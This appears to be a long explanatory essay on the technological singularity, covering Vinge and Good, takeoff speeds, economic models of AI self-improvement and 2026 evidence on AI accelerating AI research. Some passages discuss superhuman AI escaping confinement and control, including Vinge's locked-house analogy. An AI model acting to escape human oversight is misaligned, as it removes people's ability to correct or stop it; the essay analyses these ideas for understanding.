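Vinge's argument from speed also has a gap. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a deeper kind of mind. He suggested that a dog's mind would not reach human insights even if it ran fast enough to live through a thousand years. The comparison with evolution supports weak superhumanity at most, but the claim that people could not understand the outcome depends on the strong kind. Fast minds might design deeper ones, but assuming that they would succeed repeatedly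 relies on the premise missing from Good's argument.

The third part of the forecast grew out of a problem for writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to get the technology right. Their extrapolations kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". Good had said something similar. He asked of machines designed by ultraintelligent machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He also predicted, just after the passage Vinge quotes, that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way". Good never developed the idea, but Vinge named the whole event after it.

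They also disagreed about control. Good hoped for a docile machine, but Vinge thought a superhuman mind would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did, and argued that the prisoners would surely escape if they had years of their own time to plan.

The two ideas can come apart in several ways:

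| What happens | Good's intelligence explosion? | Vingean Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs ever better AI, and nobody can foresee the results | Yes | Yes |
| AI designs ever better AI, and forecasters predict the results well | Yes | No |
| Enhanced people, without ultraintelligent machines, speed up progress beyond prediction | No | Yes |
| A superhuman machine appears, but each improvement is harder than the last and progress stays slow | No | No |
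| Ordinary people and computers invent things faster than society can absorb them | No | No |

Vinge ruled out the last case himself. Without superhuman intelligence, he wrote, there would only be a glut of technical riches.

### Can a lesser mind predict a greater one?

Vinge usually defended the unpredictability claim with comparisons to animals. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More reproduces one of them. If a time traveller brought Mark Twain to 1997, people could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but a goldfish would remain "permanently clueless".

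This comparison separates two senses of "unpredictable": impossible to foresee, and impossible to understand even after an explanation. Twain could not have foreseen 1997, but he could have understood it once somebody explained it. Ordinary technology is often unpredictable in the first sense. A change that was unpredictable in the second sense would be something new, and Vinge needed that sense to set the Singularity apart from earlier surprises.

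Hanson objected to the goldfish analogy. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of any abstract thought, and that being somewhat cleverer would not help it. Humans have general language and can reason about things far outside their experience, and a group of them can understand a system too complicated for any one member. Hanson thought the future was uncertain in the usual way, with many possible outcomes, but he saw no point beyond which prediction would become impossible.

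Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he also offered a milder version, that their progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He had come to find it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person's. Its advantage would come from a vast unconscious, which it would experience as extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson accepted the milder version and said that the real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that a billion years of progress might produce a world they could not picture, but Vinge thought it might take only a few years once superhuman AI existed.

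Useful prediction does not require full understanding. A beginner at chess cannot predict a champion's next move, because anyone who could do that reliably would play as well as the champion. But the beginner can still predict with great confidence who will win. Finney made a similar point about butterflies, which know nothing about human life but handle people well enough by avoiding large animals.

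Other contributors looked for things that would stay predictable. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics and the theory of computation limit every mind, so even a superintelligence could not send a signal faster than light if physics forbids it. Vinge agreed that some clearly stated goals would remain out of reach. Nick Bostrom suggested that if people knew a superintelligence's goals, they could predict roughly what it would bring about without knowing how.

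One problem with the last suggestion is that the goals may be unknown. The beginner's forecast works because everyone knows that a chess champion is trying to win. Bostrom's method assumes that the builders give the machine the values they intend, but he allowed that they might make a serious mistake. In that case, people would most want to know what the machine would do to them, and that would be one of the hardest things to predict. A second problem is that inventions are hard to predict, because anyone who could describe a superhuman engineer's design in detail would already have done most of the engineer's work.

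So people can make useful predictions about an agent more intelligent than they are. They can't predict the details of how it will act, but they may be able to predict the general direction if they know its aims. Vinge's own writing supports this reading. In the same paper where he describes an opaque wall, he predicts that superhuman minds will escape confinement, exchange thoughts at enormous bandwidth, and copy and merge parts of themselves. When Hanson wrote about the economics of the singularity, Vinge praised the "spectacular insights", adding only that some weirdness "necessarily leaks" into the later part.

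People can also cope with things they only half understand. An essay on the blog Programmable Mutter, written shortly after Vinge's death, compares AI with markets and bureaucracies, which nobody fully understands either. People still live among them, try to moderate them and use one to check another. The comparison is only partly reassuring. Its author thinks that AI has no will of its own and is unlikely to acquire one soon, but a superhuman agent with plans would be harder to live with than a market.

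### Hard and soft takeoffs

People can also predict more when they have more time to revise their forecasts. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished between soft and hard takeoffs. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people may disagree about exactly when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps under 100 hours and comes without obvious warning signs, though the term is sometimes used more loosely for anything from hours to months. Vinge's examples of soft takeoff included Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Stross's novel *Accelerando*, and for hard takeoff he named Bear's *Blood Music*.

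In the same talk, Vinge considered fire, agriculture and the printing press as comparisons for the Singularity, and suggested that the closest one was the rise of humans among the animals. His slides don't give a reason, but the example of Twain and the goldfish suggests one. Fire, farming and printing may have changed life permanently, but they left people with the same kind of mind, so someone who had grown up without them could still learn what they were.

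Vinge thought a hard takeoff was plausible, even likely, and very dangerous. It would be more like an earthquake than a social change, and perhaps no planning could deal with it. In his 1998 replies, he described the worst case as an arms race between two countries that each believed the first superintelligence would bring final victory. As each side spied on the other, the race would shrink to a few last hours in which both took enormous risks. He hoped for a soft takeoff, and thought that in that case it would be a matter of life and death to think about what superhumans might be like. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing about them can be known.

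Vinge favoured amplifying human intelligence to make a soft takeoff more likely, since improved researchers would have a better chance of keeping up with events. He took seriously a friend's objection that people are the wrong creatures to amplify, because their brains carry millions of years of violent evolutionary history that a machine designed from scratch might lack. In response, he proposed encouraging public research and spreading the benefits widely, so that a secret military project would not be the only one.

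Events up to December 2026 look more like a soft takeoff, and Vinge's comment about disputed beginnings describes the argument over Altman's podcast remark rather well. Strictly, though, a takeoff starts from roughly human-level AI, which had not yet arrived. One form of hard takeoff looks less likely than it did in 1993. Vinge imagined researchers adjusting a few settings and being astonished when a lifeless program wakes up. AI has instead improved in public, with evaluators measuring each model, though the last stretch could still be sudden.

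### The window from 2005 to 2030

Vinge gave exact dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. Such forecasts can be badly wrong. Good guessed 1978 in a 1962 essay, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built by the end of the century.

Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's window. A minority thought that single neurons might do far more computing than people supposed, and that the largest machines might be ten billion times too weak to match the brain.

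Vinge's window covers only the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, not the length of the runaway. He wrote only that he would be *surprised* by a date outside the window, so an arrival in 2032 would count against his forecast without refuting the wider idea.

As of December 2026, the window for Vinge's forecast has four years left. Nobody has built a mind that surpasses people in every kind of intellectual work, and AI's failures on open-ended tasks suggest that something important is still missing. But the forecast is much more plausible than Good's was four years before its deadline. In 1996, no computer had yet won a match against the world chess champion. AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. Such a mind could well arrive by 2030, though the evidence isn't strong enough to count on it.

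Vinge also suggested signs to look out for, and they have had mixed results. In 1998 Vinge wrote that the Singularity would be likely if the most powerful software was no longer conventionally engineered and became unpredictable, like something biological. This sign has clearly appeared, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks that developers train instead of writing line by line, and even the developers struggle to predict their behaviour. In the interview with Marshall, Vinge said that if the Singularity came through amplifying human intelligence, a person might wake up with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that seemed as obvious as balancing a chequebook. A proof did arrive in November 2026, but it did not come from an amplified human mind.

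### What if there is no Singularity?

Vinge never treated the Singularity as certain. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) presented it as one of several possible futures for computer hardware. In another, hardware stops improving and programmers spend their time searching through ancient code or re-creating what already exists.

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described a scenario in which programmers never learn to use the extra power of new computers, and large software projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Customers then stop wanting faster chips, and manufacturers stop developing them. By 2040, ageing enthusiasts wander around retirement homes asking, "But ... but, where's the Singularity?" Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams".

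He also suggested a half-serious law to explain the failure, a counterpart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In symbols, it is

S = k · log H

where H is the effectiveness of the hardware, S is the greatest effectiveness that software can achieve on it, and k is a constant. Each doubling of H then adds the same fixed amount to S, so exponential progress in hardware produces only steady, linear progress in software, and there is no runaway. Vinge conceded that the law means little until somebody says how to measure a program's effectiveness. It does badly if the measure is METR's time horizon, which has itself been growing exponentially. A logarithmic law could produce that only if hardware improved much faster than exponentially. A measure based on judgment or reliability might give a different answer.

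Vinge described three long-term futures without a Singularity. The first was a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, which he thought could easily destroy civilisation. In the second, a "Golden Age", population gently declines, everyone becomes prosperous and people have thousands of years to catch up on the discoveries they missed. In the third, the "Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly destroy civilisation and people rebuild it. He found this more plausible than the Golden Age, and urged humanity to settle other parts of the solar system as insurance.

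In the 1993 paper, Vinge argued that fear alone could not stop the Singularity if the technology was possible, because any government that banned a useful advance in automation would only ensure that someone else got it first. He still held this view when he spoke to Marshall, but said the paper should have made clear that an unrelated disaster, such as a large nuclear war, could stop it.

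## When does AI that designs better AI become an explosion?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open how hard each new improvement would be to find. Progress speeds up if AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder, and slows down if the research gets harder faster, even though AI is still improving AI.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treated this as a question about investment. An AI uses intellectual work to increase its capacity for intellectual work, and the answer depends on the return it gets. Yudkowsky called for explicit models of these returns, and later writers have borrowed such models from the economics of technological progress.

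### Loops that fade, hold steady or speed up

Forethought, a research organisation, gives a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed stock of computers runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The papers make the software more efficient, and after two papers the same computers can run two AI researchers.

Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. The number of researchers keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish in a month and a half, and later doublings come even faster. If the pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. In the case between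 these two, each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, so the software doubles every two months.

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, including the explosive one. What matters is how much harder.

To put this in general terms, let R be all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far. Let S be the level of the software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed set of computers. The model assumes that

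S = R^r

where r, the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles whenever cumulative effort doubles. The condition for an accelerating loop follows in four steps:

1. To double S, researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r).
2. The next doubling multiplies R by the same factor again, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one.
3. AI supplies research effort in proportion to S, which is now twice as high, so the work goes twice as fast.
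4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

That factor is above 1 when r is below 1, and below 1 when r is above 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

| r | Each doubling takes | Length of the first four doublings, in months | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long as the last | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Software gains the same fixed amount each year, a shrinking share of what it already has |
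| 1 | As long as the last | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Software doubles every year |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | All later doublings fit within about 41 months of the start |

The 41 months is the sum of an infinite series of terms, each 0.707 times the last, which equals 12 / (1 − 0.707). The model is a version of Sandberg's growth equation, X′ = g · X^φ, with φ equal to 2 − 1/r. When r is greater than 1, φ is too, and X reaches infinity in a finite time.

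A fading loop can still be very fast at first. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and AI software doubles in one month when AI first takes over all the research. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year, starting from AI that could already replace human researchers.

The simple model assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as much research. In practice they duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. A fuller equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, separates this problem from the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

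S′ = δ · L^λ · S^(1 − β)

Here S′ is the rate at which software improves, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, extra researchers partly waste their effort. The higher β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. If AI supplies the labour, L grows in proportion to S, and the loop speeds up only if λ is greater than β. Wasted effort from adding researchers therefore matters a great deal for a company that plans to run a million copies of the same AI researcher.

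### Why no real loop reaches infinity

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), also from Forethought, examines what would stop a real loop before the infinity that the equation predicts.

Any set of computers has a physical limit on what programs can do with it, so software must eventually run out of improvements. As AI approaches that limit, r has to fall towards zero. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Forethought sees no reason to expect it just above the human level, since humans are merely the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. An explosion could also stop well below the limit, because training data lacks some kinds of information or because neural networks are not the best possible design.

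The time needed for each round of improvement sets another limit. The equation treats progress as continuous, but real progress comes in rounds. Researchers have an idea, test it, train a new model and put it to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a round the "generation time". If a round takes at least a month, no more than 12 fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so the year's total is finite however large the gains are.

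To reach infinity, AI would need to complete infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds would have to shrink quickly enough to keep their total length finite. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If computers' speed doubles in two years and the faster computers do the next round of research, that round takes one year, the next takes six months, and infinitely many finish within four years. If the rounds shrank more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter of the original length and so on, their total length would grow without limit.

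Some rounds of improvement take much longer than others. An AI can rewrite the software around a language model in seconds. A better method of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, takes months to develop. A successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. If nothing else changed, the quickest loops would probably soon stop producing improvements, because the software around a model is only a small part of what makes it a good researcher.

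With a minimum round length, the software in the worked example no longer becomes infinitely good at month 41. Suppose r is 2, each round makes the software twice as good, and no round can take less than three months. The first five doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and each later one takes three months. At month 41, the software is 128 times better than at the start. It then improves sixteenfold a year until it runs into some other limit.

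Whether that counts as an intelligence explosion depends on how far it goes. Progress sped up for several rounds, and growth at sixteenfold a year would soon take AI far past human researchers if the software's limits were distant enough. Growth therefore doesn't have to become infinite to count as an explosion. A quantity that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after could continue that pattern indefinitely and still be finite at every date.

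### Does the work get harder faster than the researchers improve?

Ramez Naam thinks the difficulty of designing intelligence grows faster than the intelligence itself. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he compares the problem with computational chemistry. Computers have become trillions of times more powerful per dollar since the 1950s, but chemists still can't simulate most molecules exactly. Even the fastest approximate methods need about four times as much computation for a system twice as large.

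Naam supposes that designing minds follows the same square law, and imagines an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it. It can do twice as much design work as the team, so its successor is √2 times as intelligent as it is, a gain of about 40%. That successor is only 1.4 times as good a designer as its predecessor, so its own successor is only 19% more intelligent, and later gains are smaller still. If the team's intelligence is 1 and the first AI's is 2, the next three AIs reach 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and no later AI reaches 4.

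This ceiling depends on Naam's unstated assumption that every machine works for the same length of time and starts from nothing. Researchers normally build on earlier discoveries. If research accumulates, a square law means that r is 0.5, and growth slows but never stops. Naam would still be right that there is no takeoff, but he offers the square law only as an analogy, and a different exponent would reverse the conclusion.

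Like Hanson, he also points to chip design. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which helped design the next ones, but the time between doublings stayed roughly constant. Finney's reply to Hanson applies here too, since people did most of the thinking at Intel and better chips did not increase their number.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case against sustained growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that AI will keep accelerating until it is as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. He thinks this is so unlikely at the outset that it needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

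Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies won American approval for more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going by using far more labour and capital. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem, not the researcher.

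All of that could be true with r above 1. An eighteen-fold increase in research is a little over four doublings. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times over the same period, so each doubling of research yielded roughly five doublings in chips. Forethought reports formal estimates of r of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for graphics chips, though it warns that these may be too high. Semiconductor research had steeply diminishing returns, yet its r was far above 1. On those figures, Moore's law would have accelerated if chips had done the research themselves.

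Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process and cannot speed up the rest, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast. His physical examples, such as overheating circuits and chip factories that cost billions, apply mainly to hardware. An explosion in software alone would avoid many of these limits, but software research has slow parts too.

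He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and the pattern is similar in weather prediction and protein folding. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the Elo ratings used in chess are logarithmic. A player whose rating rises steadily has exponentially growing odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the same progress is linear in ratings and exponential in odds. A feedback loop depends on how much AI research the system can do, which neither ratings nor odds measure.

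Thorstad is most convincing about how long accelerating growth would last. The philosopher David Chalmers defended the explosion partly by observing that Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an average person, produced a computer where the average person produced nothing. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the beginning of the field, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, and that it can't show that high returns last. He gives the example of a well-known 1960 model that fitted accelerating growth to the world's population and implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The model fitted well for a time, but then population growth slowed.

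The same point applies to any measured value of r. At r = 2, making software a thousand times better takes ten doublings, which require cumulative research to grow 32-fold. Returns would have to stay high throughout, well beyond the range in which anybody has measured them. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, though high returns are still evidence for one.

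Yudkowsky looked to human evolution for evidence about a longer stretch of improvement. Our ancestors' brains grew severalfold, apparently without needing ever stronger natural selection for each gain. This suggests that there was no barrier on the way to human intelligence, but we can infer little from it about higher levels.

Research capacity can also grow without any increase in intelligence. In the model, S could rise a thousandfold because the same computers can run a thousand times as many copies of one good researcher. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. A thousand times as many competent researchers would probably find ways to make a more intelligent one, but this does not follow from the equation.

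### Computing power, experiments and training time

Most AI research involves running experiments, which need computers. The historical data on software progress come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year, so some of the progress that seems to come from human effort may have come from hardware. If so, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed set of computers would spend most of their time waiting for results. Forethought adds that researchers may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale of computing, and with hardware fixed there would be no new scale to provide more of them.

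Forethought suggests several ways around the problem. With more efficient software, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same computers can run more of them. AI researchers could also remove bugs in advance, choose experiments better and stop them as soon as the answer is clear. They could also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power.

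These replies have some merit, but reducing the computing power each experiment needs helps less than it seems to. If a company uses every gain in efficiency to build a more capable model on the same computers, an experiment on its best model takes as much computing power as before. Small experiments take less, but they can replace large ones only for discoveries that still hold at full scale.

Estimates vary widely of how much more productive researchers must become to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic calculated that it would take a boost roughly ten times larger than the one it had observed among its employees. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes that to imply a boost of about 40 times and argues that the right figure is about five. It puts the AI Futures Project's estimate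 at around eight. If 40 is right, experiments are a severe bottleneck and a lot of extra thinking achieves little, but if five is right, AI could speed up progress considerably before anyone built more computers.

Training time is a separate constraint, since pretraining a leading model can take months. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective computing into the model. Repeating this would make each run shorter than the last, which could delay the point at which rounds of improvement stop getting shorter. That point would still come, because developers need some minimum time to find out whether a new model works.

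### How large are the returns to research?

Researchers estimate r from history by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. For computer algorithms in general, Forethought uses a median improvement of 28% a year on large problems, and it estimates from data on jobs and degrees that the workforce grew about 7% a year. These figures give an r of 4, which Forethought treats with great caution.

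Epoch AI made more careful estimates for particular fields. For each estimate, the last column below shows the model's prediction for a loop in which software did its own research.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 times |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 times |
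| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 | 0.77 times |
| Solving logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 0.61 times |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but their uncertainty ranges extend below it. For image recognition, which Forethought considers the most relevant field in the table, Epoch's range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers, which ignores changes in their ability or equipment. It also measured how efficiently developers could train a program, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently the finished program works.

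Forethought raised the estimates to a range of about 1 to 4 to allow for new capabilities and for improvements made after pretraining. It then lowered its best guess to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed computing power. These are the values in the top and bottom rows of the 12-month example, so the best guess covers everything from a loop in which each doubling takes twice as long as the last to one in which infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months.

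*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also gives estimates on both sides of 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and it finds serious faults in the data on research effort and results. More historical data of the same kind is unlikely to settle the matter. An experiment could vary the number of researchers or the amount of computing power while holding the other constant, which almost never happens in past data.

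### How much AI research does AI do now?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated how much of the work Claude had led, and people supervised that work. The models' ratings may be biased, though a consistent bias would affect the level more than the trend. Claude's share of the progress may also be smaller than its share of the work, since the hardest decisions may fall in the part it didn't lead.

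One of those decisions is what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of this. Claude proposed the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, and Anthropic compared its choice with the human researcher's. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The article also reports that once Claude was writing much more code, the speed of human review became the new bottleneck.

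OpenAI's agents now put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In June they put in less than people did. The figure counts effort, so an agent that spends all day on a failed experiment raises it as much as one that makes a discovery. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than the amount of code and the number of experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

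The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduces the estimate to 1.4.

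METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. If Claude had done the estimated 26% of the work instantly and people had done the rest at their usual speed, the pace would have risen only to about 1.35 times its old level, so Claude presumably also speeds up the work that people lead.

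A reader can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

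### Why a faster laboratory is not yet an explosion

AI now does part of the work of producing better AI, so partial recursive self-improvement has begun. It becomes an explosion only if each round of improvement makes the next one faster.

If a laboratory starts working at twice its old speed and stays there, it doubles its software every six months instead of every 12, but the interval never gets any shorter than that. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a more extreme case, in which AI makes research ten times as fast and the shape of the curve does not change. The world would get a decade's progress every year, which could be extremely dangerous but would still be a linear speed-up.

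Visibly accelerating progress may not mean that r is above 1. While AI is taking over research from people, total research effort rises quickly, and progress accelerates whatever the returns are. Suppose AI suddenly multiplies a laboratory's effort by ten and r is only 0.5. The next doubling takes 1.2 months instead of 12, and the following ones take 2.4, 4.8, 9.6 and 19.2 months. The software becomes eight times better in the first eight months or so, and observers might well think that an explosion had started. But by the fifth doubling, progress is slower than it was before AI took over.

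For this reason, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* distinguishes between the initial speed-up from automation and the returns to research that follow it. The 2026 evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI is mostly about the initial speed-up. People still lead most of the work at Anthropic, so its recent pace is weak evidence of how a fully automated loop would behave.

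Anthropic's own warning threshold also measures speed. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company reaches "dramatic acceleration" when its progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk. A laboratory could meet either test and then slow down. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence applies only if the acceleration compounds.

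Nobody has yet observed an accelerating loop, but the evidence so far makes one a serious possibility. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. A twofold speed-up while AI leads only a quarter of the work also makes the most pessimistic estimates of the experimental bottleneck harder to believe.

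To observe an explosion, researchers would need to track how long successive doublings take after AI has taken over nearly all the work, and to allow for growth in computing power. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute, because their rate of growth depends on the scale used. METR's time horizon, for example, could become infinite for an AI that never failed at the kinds of task tested, however long, but that AI might still be unable to invent a new training method. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proposes that companies report how long each round of pretraining and later training takes, because those times would have to keep falling in an explosion. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that almost all the relevant data come from what companies choose to release.

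## What is a singularity in Stross's broad sense, and what makes a change irreversible?

Charles Stross's novel *Singularity Sky* (2003) has two singularities, and AI causes only one of them. The AI singularity is over long before the story begins. A review in the magazine *Strange Horizons* places it in the late twenty-first century, when a superintelligence called the Eschaton comes into being before people notice that anything has happened. The second singularity takes place on Rochard's World, a pre-industrial colony, when visitors called the Festival arrive in orbit with machines that make physical goods to order and need nobody to run or repair them.

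In *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (Lebkowsky, 2003), an online discussion of the book, Stross described the Eschaton as partly a way of getting round "the Vingean singularity", which he saw as an obstacle to writing space opera. This let him write about a society that technology overwhelms for other reasons.

The narrator calls the colony's upheaval an "economic singularity". *Too Close to the Blowtorch of Progress* (Appell, 2025) quotes the narrator defining a singularity as "a historical cusp at which the rate of change goes exponential", heading rapidly for infinity. The narrator adds that a fast one tears up economies and ways of thought "like an artillery barrage". This definition is loose, since exponential growth never reaches infinity, but it clearly concerns speed. It doesn't require AI or lasting effects.

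Stross said in the 2003 discussion that the machines had brought "transient wealth", headaches and atrocities to Rochard's World but hadn't changed the colonists' basic attitudes. Most of the colonists eventually went back to what they knew, because the new technology was unreliable and could kill people who didn't understand it.

This means that Stross's clearest example may not qualify as a Strossian singularity if the term is defined as a change with no way back. The word "most" leaves open the possibility that the change was irreversible, since a minority who kept the machines might have been enough to stop the old society from re-forming. But the simplest conclusion is that change can be extremely fast and violent without being permanent.

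Stross also suggested that the machines failed to take hold because some tools don't fit some people's view of the world. He pointed out that revolutionary communist governments often began with literacy campaigns, because people who can't read can't receive new ideas. If he is right, a technology is more likely to last when people's skills and beliefs change along with it.

### An argument about the date

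Characters in "Router", a chapter of Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), disagree about whether the singularity has happened. The chapter first appeared as a magazine story in September 2002. Sixty-three people have had their minds copied into software and are travelling to another star in a ship the size of a drink can. In a simulated bar, a journalist asks some of them whether they believe in the singularity and, if so, when it happened.

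Pierre first compares the idea to the Christian rapture, then says it happened four years ago, when the ship's computers started running their minds. Su Ang puts it decades earlier, when one of the characters freed some lobsters whose minds scientists had copied into computers. Boris says it hasn't happened, because a singularity means an infinite rate of change, after which nobody from before it could predict anything. Pierre replies that it happened on 6 June 1969, when one computer sent the first packets of data to another over what became the internet, and that nobody could have predicted the later world from what came before. (In reality the first message went out on 29 October that year.)

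Boris calls the whole idea recycled religion. Ang reminds him that he is software orbiting a brown dwarf, and asks how he can call a fundamental change in the human condition nonsense. Boris concedes that uploading isn't nonsense but maintains that the singularity is.

The characters agree about all the events but disagree about which of them to call the singularity. Boris's test is close to Vinge's, with a literal infinity added. Ang's test, a fundamental change in the human condition, is the closest in the scene to the broad sense. Pierre offers two dates within a few lines, and because the chapter is set in the fifth decade of this century, they are more than 60 years apart. This suggests that a definition based on unpredictability can fit almost any important invention if one looks back from far enough away.

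*Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a third definition from the novel's narrator, who calls the singularity "a vanishing point beyond which extrapolating progress becomes meaningless". At the height of the upheaval, the narrator says that eight in ten living humans are part of it, and calls it the most inclusive revolution in the human condition since the discovery of speech. The comparison is useful because speech spread without machines and people have never given it up.

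Stross does not seem to have stated the broad sense directly, so the definition used here is a reconstruction. The idea of rapid change comes from *Singularity Sky*, the change in the human condition from *Accelerando*, and the permanence largely from other people's descriptions. Canavan's *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2008) quotes a Guardian interviewer who wrote that a singularity "irrevocably alters human existence". A Strange Horizons reviewer wrote of a "point of no return", and Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) describes a break with history.

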